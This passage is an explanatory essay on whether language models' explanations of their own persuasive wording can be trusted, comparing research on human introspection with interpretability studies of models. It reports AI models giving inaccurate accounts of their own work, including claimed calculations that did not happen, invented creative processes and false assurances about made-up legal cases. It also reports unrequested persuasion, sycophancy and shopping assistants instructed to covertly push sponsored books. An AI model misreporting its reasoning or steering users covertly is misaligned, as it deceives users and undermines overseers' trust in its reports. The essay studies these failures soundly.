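# Should we trust language models' explanations of their own persuasive tactics?

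## What people ask when they ask a model why it phrased something that way

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their replies often change what readers believe or choose. A persuasive tactic is any choice of wording, content or emphasis that tends to have that effect, intended or not, such as a statistic, a compliment, or a reservation about only one of two options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion about as broadly, counting rational argument as well as emotional appeals, and reserves "manipulation" for influence that works without the person's full awareness. A user who notices a tactic can ask the model about it, and the model will usually give a fluent self-explanation, meaning its own statement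 of why it produced an output. Whether the user should believe it depends first on what they were asking.

In an invented case, a shopper asks an online bookshop's chat assistant for a novel for a long train journey. The assistant offers a sea story and a family saga. It calls the sea story gripping from the first page, and says the saga's characters are well drawn, though "some readers find it slow". The shopper buys the sea story and later asks why the assistant said that about the saga. The assistant replies that it wanted to give a balanced picture so that the shopper could choose the book that suited them best.

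The shopper's "why" could have been any of four questions: which tactic the sentence contains, what aim it served, what caused the model to write it, or what effect it had on the shopper. The model's reply is a good answer, and a human bookseller might sincerely give the same one, but it covers only the aim. Most people would think it also explained the cause.

Each of these questions also carries an unstated contrast. The bank robber Willie Sutton said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. That explains why he preferred banks to other places, but his questioner had wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) begin *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* with this story and test how listeners pick the contrast. They wrote 15 short scenes about everyday actions, such as a woman opening a window, and asked which of three contrasts a questioner had in mind. People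 mostly chose whatever they thought could have happened instead. The most common human choice was also the most common choice of Llama-3.1-70B in 12 scenes and of GPT-5.2 in 10, while two smaller models matched it in only six and five. None of the scenes involved a model's own words, but a model explaining its phrasing also risks answering the wrong question. The shopper may wonder why the assistant mentioned slowness at all, why it attributed the complaint to "some readers", or why it gave no such reservation about the sea story. A wish for balance would explain why the assistant mentioned a drawback, but not why it did so for only one of the books.

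### How a model comes to write a sentence

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes the whole conversation so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Producing "Some readers find it slow" took at least five of these steps. The numbers the model computes between the text and the probabilities are called activations, and nobody in the conversation sees them.

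A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models completed a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. Activations representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line. When the researchers subtracted them, the line ended in "habit" instead. So activations can represent a later word and shape the words that lead up to it. A preference for the sea story could, in principle, also be in place before the model writes the first word about the saga.

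A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns text into activations. Training adjusts them, and they then stay fixed. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, including many explanations people have given of their own behaviour. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, often based on human ratings. If raters liked recommendations that mention a drawback, the model may have learned to mention one without ever being instructed to. Raters can also favour explanations that sound considerate.

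Two other kinds of text, system prompts and reasoning traces, can influence a reply without the user seeing them. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the business running the chatbot places at the start of the conversation. It can state an aim explicitly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told shopping assistants to steer people towards sponsored books and, in one version, to hide that they were doing so. A reasoning trace is text that some models write to work out an answer before giving it. The trace affects the answer because the model processes it like any other text, but it is still output, and nothing guarantees that it records everything that happened in the activations.

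When the shopper asks "why", the model generates its explanation token by token, just as it generated the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) infers from this that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. That inference is somewhat hasty, because the software keeps or recomputes the internal values from the earlier words for use in later steps, so part of the original computation could influence the explanation. Experiments are needed to establish whether it does, and whether this makes the explanation any more accurate.

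### What would make each answer true

Naming the tactic requires the least evidence, just the text and a definition. "Some readers find it slow" attributes a criticism to unnamed other people, which makes it a form of social proof (an appeal to what others think or do). It also sets a reservation about one book against unmixed praise of the other. The model can check this from the conversation as well as any reader can. It needs no insight into itself, so a different model with the same transcript would do just as well. It also matters whether any readers did find the saga slow. If the shop's reviews contain no such complaint, the assistant made it up, and a model with access to the reviews could find that out too.

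Any aim behind the phrase could belong to the shop, the developer or the model itself. Evidence of the shop's aim would be in the system prompt, and evidence of the developer's would be in the training records. The model itself had an aim only if it would adjust its wording to bring about some result. For example, it would drop the remark for a shopper who already leaned towards the sea story and press it on one who leaned towards the saga. A model can process its system prompt, so it could report an instruction accurately, unless the prompt also tells it not to reveal it. It has no such record of its training to consult, and it cannot rerun the conversation with a different shopper, as an outside experimenter can. There may also have been no aim behind the phrase, in which case any answer that gives one is false.

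The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates "normative" reasons, which favour or justify an act, from "motivating" reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and is guided by. A system that has learned from millions of human justifications can usually offer a normative reason for what it wrote. Giving a balanced picture, for example, is a good justification for mentioning a drawback, but it may not be what guided the assistant.

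To establish the cause, experimenters have to change one thing and see whether the sentence changes. They could delete the one review that complains about the pace, offer the saga first, or tell the assistant that the shop now promotes the saga. If the reservation appears with whichever book comes second, it was caused by position rather than a concern for balance. The software picks tokens with some randomness, so experimenters have to compare rates over many runs. They can also alter the activations directly, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rabbit.

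The model in the conversation can do none of this. At most, it could have some usable trace of its own activations. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. A lucky guess fails this test, as does a true statement that the model repeats from what people have written about language models in general.

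The remark's effect is a fact about the shopper, and measuring it requires knowing what the shopper would have bought without the remark. Nobody can observe that for one person. The best available measure is an average, from an experiment that shows the remark to some shoppers at random and withholds it from others. Asking the shopper is less reliable than it seems, since people often misidentify what swayed them. The model receives only what the shopper types next. It can predict that other readers' complaints put buyers off, but that prediction is about people in general, and a well-read stranger could make it too.

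### Faithful, plausible and made-up explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations could raise plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, noted that faithfulness is hard to measure because the true cause is not available for comparison. They instead checked whether a model's explanations were consistent with its own behaviour, and the results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

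A model can misdescribe how it reached an answer, even in simple arithmetic. Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path in the model approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the columns and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add but not the way Claude had done it, and few readers would think to doubt the explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them.

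How plausible an explanation seems depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. In the bookshop, an employee who knew that the publisher of the sea story was paying for promotion would find the talk of balance less convincing than the shopper did. Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, makes explanations more plausible than they should be. This is a problem for explanations of persuasion, because the explanation can itself be persuasive. "So that you could choose the book that suited you best" compliments the shopper's independence just as the shopper has begun to suspect the advice.

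An unfaithful explanation can be a confabulation rather than a lie. In people, a confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's reasons. Applied to a model, the word means only that the account is made up and does not serve to conceal anything, with no claim about sincerity. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model wrote, among other things, that it had "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the rhythm. It had no means of doing so. Nothing in the exchange gave it a reason to hide how it had written the poem, and it most likely imitated the way human poets talk about their work.

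Lying also requires that the system contain information contradicting the statement, and that the false statement serve to hide that information from the listener. Bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described as talk produced without regard for whether it is true, falls between the two. Anthropic uses the term for cases in which Claude, asked for the cosine of a large number, claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers could find no sign of. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find the calculation is weaker evidence than the positive finding about addition.

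The assistant's reply about a balanced picture could be faithful, a confabulation or a concealment, and the shopper would see the same words in each case. The reply is close to faithful if the shop gave no instruction, reviewers do complain about the pace, and the assistant passes on such complaints about whichever book receives them. It is a confabulation if post-training left the model with a habit of attaching a reservation to the second item in any pair. It is a concealment if the shop used the system prompt to tell the assistant to sell the sea story and hide that it was doing so, whether or not a model can lie in the full sense.

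### Tactics that nobody asked for

Most chatbot conversations have no sponsor, but the chatbot may still use persuasive techniques. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) use the title phrase for such techniques in everyday exchanges that do not call for persuasion. Their example is a student who writes that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. Along with the advice the student asked for, the model cites statistics that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen 40%. These statistics reassure the student and nudge them towards seeking help, and the student could reasonably ask why the model included them.

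To find out how common this is, the researchers took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of complicated things, and turned each into a one-sentence question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, from venting to arguing. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3 played the assistant. The researchers told the assistant only to write the next reply in one set of conversations, and told it to be persuasive in a comparison set. The two sets totaled 6,000 conversations.

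Without being instructed to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 annotated turns. They used logical appeals in 68.9% of turns and framing, which presents the facts in a particular light, in 34.3%. Among 372 highly upvoted human comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained at least one technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal.

The near-total figure for models is due in large part to the taxonomy of 40 techniques used to produce it. One worked example in the annotation instructions labels a plain account of how nicotine patches and gum reduce cravings as a logical appeal. By that standard, a competent answer to a question counts as persuasion, and ordinary argument certainly does. The label still distinguishes some texts from others, since more than a third of the human comments did not receive it. But people write forum comments for strangers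 and often keep them short, while a long, structured reply has more room for techniques of every kind.

The annotator was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five language models under audit. Its precision was 58.3% against the labels of two human experts on 53 replies, so roughly four in ten of its labels matched nothing that either expert had marked. The finding that almost every turn contains some technique probably holds despite that error rate, but the exact share of any one technique is less certain. No real person took part as a user, so the numbers describe what models write and don't measure whether it persuades anyone.

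The simulated user's style made little difference overall to the tactics models used, but the subject made a large difference. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of mental health turns, compared with 19.6% of all turns. Qwen3 leaned towards positive emotion and affirmation, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards logic and evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues attribute these differences between models to training data and post-training, which is likely, though they did not test this by varying any model's training. If they are right, part of the true answer to "why did you encourage me?" lies in decisions a developer made before the conversation began, and the transcript doesn't record them.

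When the models had instructions to persuade, logical appeal rose by 8.4 percentage points to 77.4%, and framing rose by 18.4 points. Reflective thinking, which means asking questions that prompt users to examine their own situation, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. Some of this shift may come from the wording of the prompt, which also cast the model as an expert in simplifying complex information. Logical appeal and framing were the two most common techniques with and without the instruction, which suggests a milder conclusion than that of Poungpeth and colleagues, who say that research on deliberately persuasive models bears little resemblance to what happens in everyday conversations. Over thousands of replies, a lack of reflective questions might reveal that a model is trying to persuade. In a single reply, an argument or a slanted emphasis is weak evidence of that aim, since models without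 the instruction often produce both.

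## What experiments found about people explaining their own behaviour

In many experiments, psychologists have asked people to explain their choices and could check the answers, because they had arranged the situation themselves and knew at least one thing that had influenced the choice. The bookshop's customer has no comparable knowledge of what influenced the assistant.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments on how people explain their own behaviour, added several new ones, and argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. The article had 2,633 citations by May 2006, according to *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson and Hall, 2006). Most later work on the subject either extends or attacks Nisbett and Wilson's article.

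### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments.

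The knit or weave would be a good reason to prefer one pair of stockings to another, but it cannot explain a preference between identical pairs. The bookshop assistant's stated reason, balance, could likewise be a good one that did not affect what the assistant did.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study tests the wrong thing. On this view, introspection should reveal the process of deciding, and the stockings' position was a cause of the decision rather than part of that process. A shopper might accurately report comparing the pairs and coming to prefer the last one, without being able to know that its position caused the preference. This objection may well succeed in defending introspection, but it doesn't help people who ask for an explanation, because they usually want to know the cause.

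People make the same kind of error when they have less to be embarrassed about. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to prompt a particular answer in a later task. "Ocean" and "moon", for instance, were meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

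In an older experiment, published in 1931, Norman Maier found that people credited the wrong cause even when the right one was in plain view. He asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach both at once. Once they were stuck, he casually set a cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to one cord to make a pendulum. Slightly less than a third ever mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Before the swinging cord, some people had seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not.

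People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 students to predict how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some read a description promising that the shocks would do "no permanent damage", and the rest read one without that promise. The promise made no difference to the predictions. Most of the students who read it still said it had affected them, and more than 80% of these said it had made them willing to take more shock. Students who had not read it thought it would have affected them in the same way. A reader's report that a reassurance worked is therefore weak evidence that it did.

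People may not notice when they have changed their minds. In a 1973 experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson, Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put like-minded students in a discussion with a confederate who argued skilfully for the other side, and the students' opinions moved sharply. The researchers then asked students to recall their original answers and warned them that they would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers well, but those who had taken part recalled their original opinions as being close to their new ones. None of them said that the discussion had changed their position.

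These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be mistaken, although they admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The factor they varied was often one of several causes, so a student who named a different one could have been right that it played a part.

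### Strangers who give the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people make these errors because they infer the causes of their responses instead of remembering what went on in their minds. People judge which of the causes they can think of would plausibly produce such a response, relying on theories that most people around them share. For example, someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked only that their worst enemies weren't there. The answer may well be true, but only because the general theory happened to fit their case.

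If so, a stranger who has only a description of the situation should give much the same answers as the person who was in it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied four details in the file: her looks, her academic record, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The women made four judgements of the applicant and said how much each of the five factors had affected each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

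The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The women were right about nearly all the effects on their judgements of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. Both groups did about equally badly on the other three judgements.

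Based on this result, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a new standard, under which a correct explanation shows awareness of the cause only if it is more accurate than what an observer would guess from a general description of the situation. Researchers have been able to apply this test to language models as well because it requires no theory of what goes on inside the person explaining.

The test can show that evidence of people's direct access to the causes of their behaviour is missing, but it is less able to prove that they lack such access. When participants and observers make the same mistakes, the natural explanation is that they share a theory. When both are right, the participants could have used that theory or known the cause directly, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. Participants who are more accurate than observers may still lack direct access, since they could be relying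 on private facts, such as who was at the party, without perceiving how those facts produced their enjoyment.

In 1978 Smith and Miller replied that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position as stated, because it treated wrong reports as failures of introspective access and right ones as theories that happened to fit. Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Bellows had compared averages across all participants, which can hide what each person knows. Suppose the spilled coffee lowered half the readers' opinions of the applicant and raised the other half's equally. The average effect would be zero, and every reader who reported an influence would appear mistaken, even if each report was accurate.

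Smith and Miller reanalysed the data person by person and found evidence that the women did have some access. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a thesis that reviews the dispute, describes the correlations as small but significant. The original figures are also less reliable than they look, because each correlation in the table compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. A correlation of 0.11 or −0.31 from five pairs is compatible with a good deal of real accuracy.

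Several critics added that the participants had seen only one version of the situation. Someone who has read only the file that mentions the coffee has little basis for saying what the coffee changed. Nisbett and Lee Ross answered that the same is true in ordinary life, where nobody meets both a warm and a cold version of the same teacher. A model in a single conversation is in the same position as those participants.

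Experiments in which people judged many varied cases have given mixed results. MacCoun describes one by Wright and Rip in which 140 high-school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges. Participants reported what had influenced their rankings more accurately than their relatives could. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. The women's later accounts of what had affected their mood differed widely from the pattern in their daily records, and observers guessed almost the same influences as the women had named. In MacCoun's own experiment, people judged 32 individuals from descriptions. They reported their reasons with some accuracy, but were not significantly more accurate when told to think aloud or pay careful attention.

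### Explaining a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues avoided much of this argument by having people explain a choice they had never made. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected face instead. Most people did not notice the swap and explained why they had preferred that face. Some praised a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. The failure to notice is called choice blindness. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, put the share of undetected swaps at 79.6%.

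*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes a study that compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with those they gave for swapped ones. The researchers found no significant difference in qualities such as certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity. A confident, detailed explanation may therefore sound the same whether or not the person made the choice being explained, though this does not prove that people also invented the reasons for their real choices.

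How many swaps people appear to detect depends partly on when the experimenter asks. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87 adolescents detected only about 10% of swaps at the time, but 55 to 58% when the researchers counted what they said afterwards. Some may have noticed and kept quiet. Others may have suspected nothing until the questions hinted at a trick, and then decided that they had noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements, among other evidence, to argue that many people do detect the swap and that detecting it is a separate step from reporting it. If so, some people who gave smooth explanations suspected something and went along with it, which is not confabulation in the strict sense.

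Petitmengin and her colleagues thought people could do better with help, so they repeated the experiment and had an expert interviewer guide participants in describing how they had made some of their choices. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* reports that participants detected 80% of the swaps when they had this help. It concludes that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can gain access to them through specific mental acts. The improvement is striking, but it doesn't establish that conclusion, because detecting a swap requires remembering which face one picked. A guided description could strengthen that memory without uncovering what had made the face attractive.

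A made-up explanation can also have consequences. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that within seconds people may come to like the option swapped in for the one they chose more than they did before. An explanation that misdescribes their original choice may therefore accurately describe their next one.

The most extreme cases come from a few patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech and receives what appears on the right side of the visual field. The right half receives what appears on the left and guides the left hand. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to pictures that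 went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The half of his brain that was speaking had not seen the snow. It had seen the claw and the two hands, and it produced a reason that connected them. Because there are so few of these patients and their brains are so unusual, we can't tell from this case how often intact brains do the same. But it does show that a person can give a sensible explanation of an action when the part of the brain giving the explanation has no information about the action's cause.

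### When people do know their reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that studies like Nisbett and Wilson's had mostly asked people for things they could not be expected to know. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds a little information for a short time. They can retrieve an answer if the question comes promptly and asks for something specific, but they have to infer one if it comes late or concerns something they never attended to. Some of the questions practically invited inference, such as asking participants why they took more shock than average, which required a comparison with strangers that was never in their memory.

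In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people said on each trial how they were going to sort. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Such close agreement is less surprising than it seems, because a rule that someone has just stated can guide what they do next, which an explanation given afterwards cannot do.

Ericsson and Simon also describe a boy who had learned to tell from a pattern whether he was about to win at a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said, accurately, that he did not know. Their further questions led him to give a false explanation.

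The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, what they plan, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accept that people theorise when they have no relevant memory to report. Neither pair would expect shoppers to report the effect of an item's position, because few would have paid attention to it.

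For a long time, there was no good test of the ordinary case, in which a person weighs several considerations and knows what they are. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reported one. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices.

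When people chose between homes, the weights they reported giving to each feature correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 on average in one study and 0.86 in another. For films, the correlation was 0.57. Before learning the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44 for homes, and the senior faculty among them predicted 0.32. People were less accurate in describing their overall method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

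Morris and colleagues also ran a harder observer test than Nisbett's. Their observers saw all the choices a participant had made and earned more money the more accurately they described them. The participants, who had no such incentive, still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers who resembled their participant demographically did no better than the others, which counts against the idea that participants were merely applying a theory about people like themselves. The researchers acknowledge that participants could still have drawn on private knowledge of their own past tastes. But the participants' greater accuracy is evidence of awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard.

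The conditions favoured accurate reports, because the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed the attributes in words. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations stayed at 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The task did not test whether people knew about influences outside the table, such as the order of the options, which the stocking shoppers had failed to recognise.

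Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People's choice method, their understanding of the questions and how well the mathematical models fitted their choices explained at most about a quarter of that variation. None of the personal traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people said they had, reliably predicted who would do well. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* suggests that differences between decisions may matter more than differences between people. If its title is right, people are most likely to invent explanations confidently when they had little basis for their decision. Asking them to choose among four identical pairs of stockings would then be a nearly ideal way to produce such explanations.

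### Persuaders who convince themselves

In most of these experiments, people chose things for themselves. People trying to persuade others have an additional reason to explain their behaviour incorrectly, because attributing it to an honest motive is more comfortable and often more effective.

The Princeton psychologist Emily Pronin uses the term "introspection illusion" for people's tendency to treat their own introspection as a reliable guide to their motives while discounting other people's. They do this even after reading detailed reports of other people's introspection. This helps explain why people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In a sample of more than 600 US residents, over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and one person thought they were more biased. Someone who searches their own mind for a wish to mislead and finds none will conclude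 that they gave fair advice, but the advice could still have been slanted, because people can be biased without feeling any wish to mislead.

Debating competitions assign sides at random, so they can show whether having to argue a side changes what a persuader believes. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions and paid them for accurate answers. Before the debate started, debaters' beliefs about relevant facts had already shifted towards the side they had to argue, and they had become more confident in its case. The effect persisted after they had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. It also persisted when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger, so the debaters probably believed the answers they gave. A 2019 version of the paper reports that debaters also became more willing to donate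 to causes in line with their side.

The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, and the researchers measured what debaters believed, not how they explained their beliefs. Still, a debater who says "I argued for this because the evidence supports it" could sincerely hold the belief without realising that it came partly from a random draw. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a post by researchers on the project, suggests why people might come to believe what they argue for. In a laboratory experiment, the chance to earn money by persuading others made people more confident about their own performance on an intelligence test. That confidence made them more persuasive, through their manner as well as their words.

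### Which conditions carry over to other explainers

The human evidence gives no general rate of accuracy, but it suggests some things to check before believing an explanation from any source. One is whether the cause was available to whatever produced the explanation. The renters had the attributes in front of them and knowingly weighed them, whereas the split-brain patient's speaking half never received the snow. Availability is not enough, because people can fail to recognise a cause they have seen or remember, as Maier's participants did with the swinging cord and the students did with their word pairs.

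The accuracy of people's explanations also depends on whether the true cause is one they would ordinarily think of. Good grades do make a person seem intelligent, so the common theory gives the right answer. But common theories tend to leave out influences such as order, the wording of a question, the presence of bystanders and the absence of something expected. An explanation that mentions none of these may be complete, or its source may be one that would omit them even if they had an effect. Only an experiment that varies these influences can show which is true.

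People explain their behaviour more accurately when they are asked soon afterwards about something specific they attended to than when they are asked a general "why". Pressing someone who has said "I don't know" can produce a false answer. The confidence and detail of an explanation are weak evidence that it is accurate. Even a correct explanation may not show self-knowledge, because an outsider with the same information might have given the same one. If the person gains from looking fair, a fair-sounding motive needs more support than a neutral one.

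Some of this may not transfer to language models. A person's memory of a decision fades within minutes, but a model can process the exact words of the earlier conversation again, so a delay may not do the same damage. Ericsson and Simon's advice depends on knowing what a person was attending to, and researchers have not settled on an equivalent for a model. The split-brain comparison is also loose, because the same network writes both the recommendation and the explanation, though the information that shaped the recommendation may still not reach the explanation.

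The larger difference between models and people is that models learn from human explanations. When a model explains its behaviour using a shared theory of what moves people, it applies that theory to a different kind of system, so the theory may fail where it would have worked for a person. For example, Claude said it added numbers by the method taught in school, which would usually have been true of a person but was not true of Claude. Models are also trained on many accounts of people's motives, written by the sort of people who would serve as observers, so it would not be surprising if a model's reasons matched the observers'.

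## The case that models invent their explanations afterwards

When someone asks a language model why it wrote a sentence, it generates the answer in the same way it generated the sentence. Sceptics argue that the answer is therefore a made-up justification, which gives the user no information about what caused the original wording. Sarkar (2024), a researcher at Microsoft, puts this view bluntly in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. He calls such answers "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He contrasts them with explanations that other software derives from a model's workings, for example by measuring how much each input word contributed to an output.

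Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Sarkar but reach a milder conclusion: models' explanations are "questionably faithful" but could still help people make decisions. At its strongest, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. A model's explanation is new text. The model generates it after the original output, without access to the process that produced that output.
2. Models learned what explanations sound like from people explaining what people do.
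3. Ordinary training never rewards a model for naming the true cause of its own output.
4. A model will therefore give the reason a person would give, whether or not that reason had any effect.

On this view, many explanations could still be true, just as Nisbett and Wilson's participants were right whenever the common theory happened to apply to them. But a user would learn no more by asking the model than by asking a stranger who had read the conversation.

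Sarkar's main illustration is less convincing than the argument. Two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it assured them that they were and that legal databases contained them. This is a good reason not to verify a model's output by asking the same model. But the lawyers had not asked why ChatGPT wrote the citations, so its assurance was a false claim about case law rather than an explanation of its own output.

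Sarkar also sets a high standard for a real explanation, which would have to refer to things like the model's training data, parameters or activations. Few users want an explanation of that kind. If the bookshop assistant called the saga slow because one review complained about its pace, "a reviewer complained about the pace" is a faithful explanation, even though it doesn't mention activations. Sarkar himself points out that people can explain each other's behaviour without mentioning neurons.

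### What a model can still draw on

A model has some access to its earlier processing. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and in most designs each layer computes two lists of numbers for the token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and takes in a mix of the corresponding values, weighted by how well their keys match. Later text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software can store and reuse them. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this store as an internal state that summarises the sequence so far.

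Sarkar argues that an explanation cannot reflect information about the original process that the model cannot access. In a continuing conversation, the model can access some of that information. When the shopper asks why the assistant called the saga slow, the keys and values from that sentence are still available and feed into the explanation.

The store is incomplete, however. The model can read a stored value only at the layer that produced it, so it can use what the top layers worked out about an earlier word only when little processing is left before the next word. Software outside the network also chooses each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If "slow" and "long" were almost equally probable, nothing in the activations explains why the software picked "slow".

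In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored values can affect what a model reports. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a scripted exchange, they added a pattern of activations representing a concept, such as love or programming. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words of the exchange were the same with or without the injection, so the model could detect it only from the stored values.

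With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might read its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Information from earlier processing can therefore reach a model's answer, although this model denied the injection by default. A planted concept is also much simpler than the mix of influences behind an ordinary sentence.

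When a user pastes the assistant's reply into a new chat and asks about it there, the model has less information about how the reply was produced. It computes new activations for the pasted words, which differ from the originals because the system prompt and earlier messages are missing. Some chat services also remove the reasoning trace before the user's next message. The model then has to explain its answer without the text that helped produce it, which makes it more like an outside reader.

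### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Access to earlier processing doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) analyse in full the sum that Claude explained differently from how it solved it. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. To make the network easier to interpret, they built a stand-in for parts of it out of "features", units that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how these features influenced one another to produce the answer.

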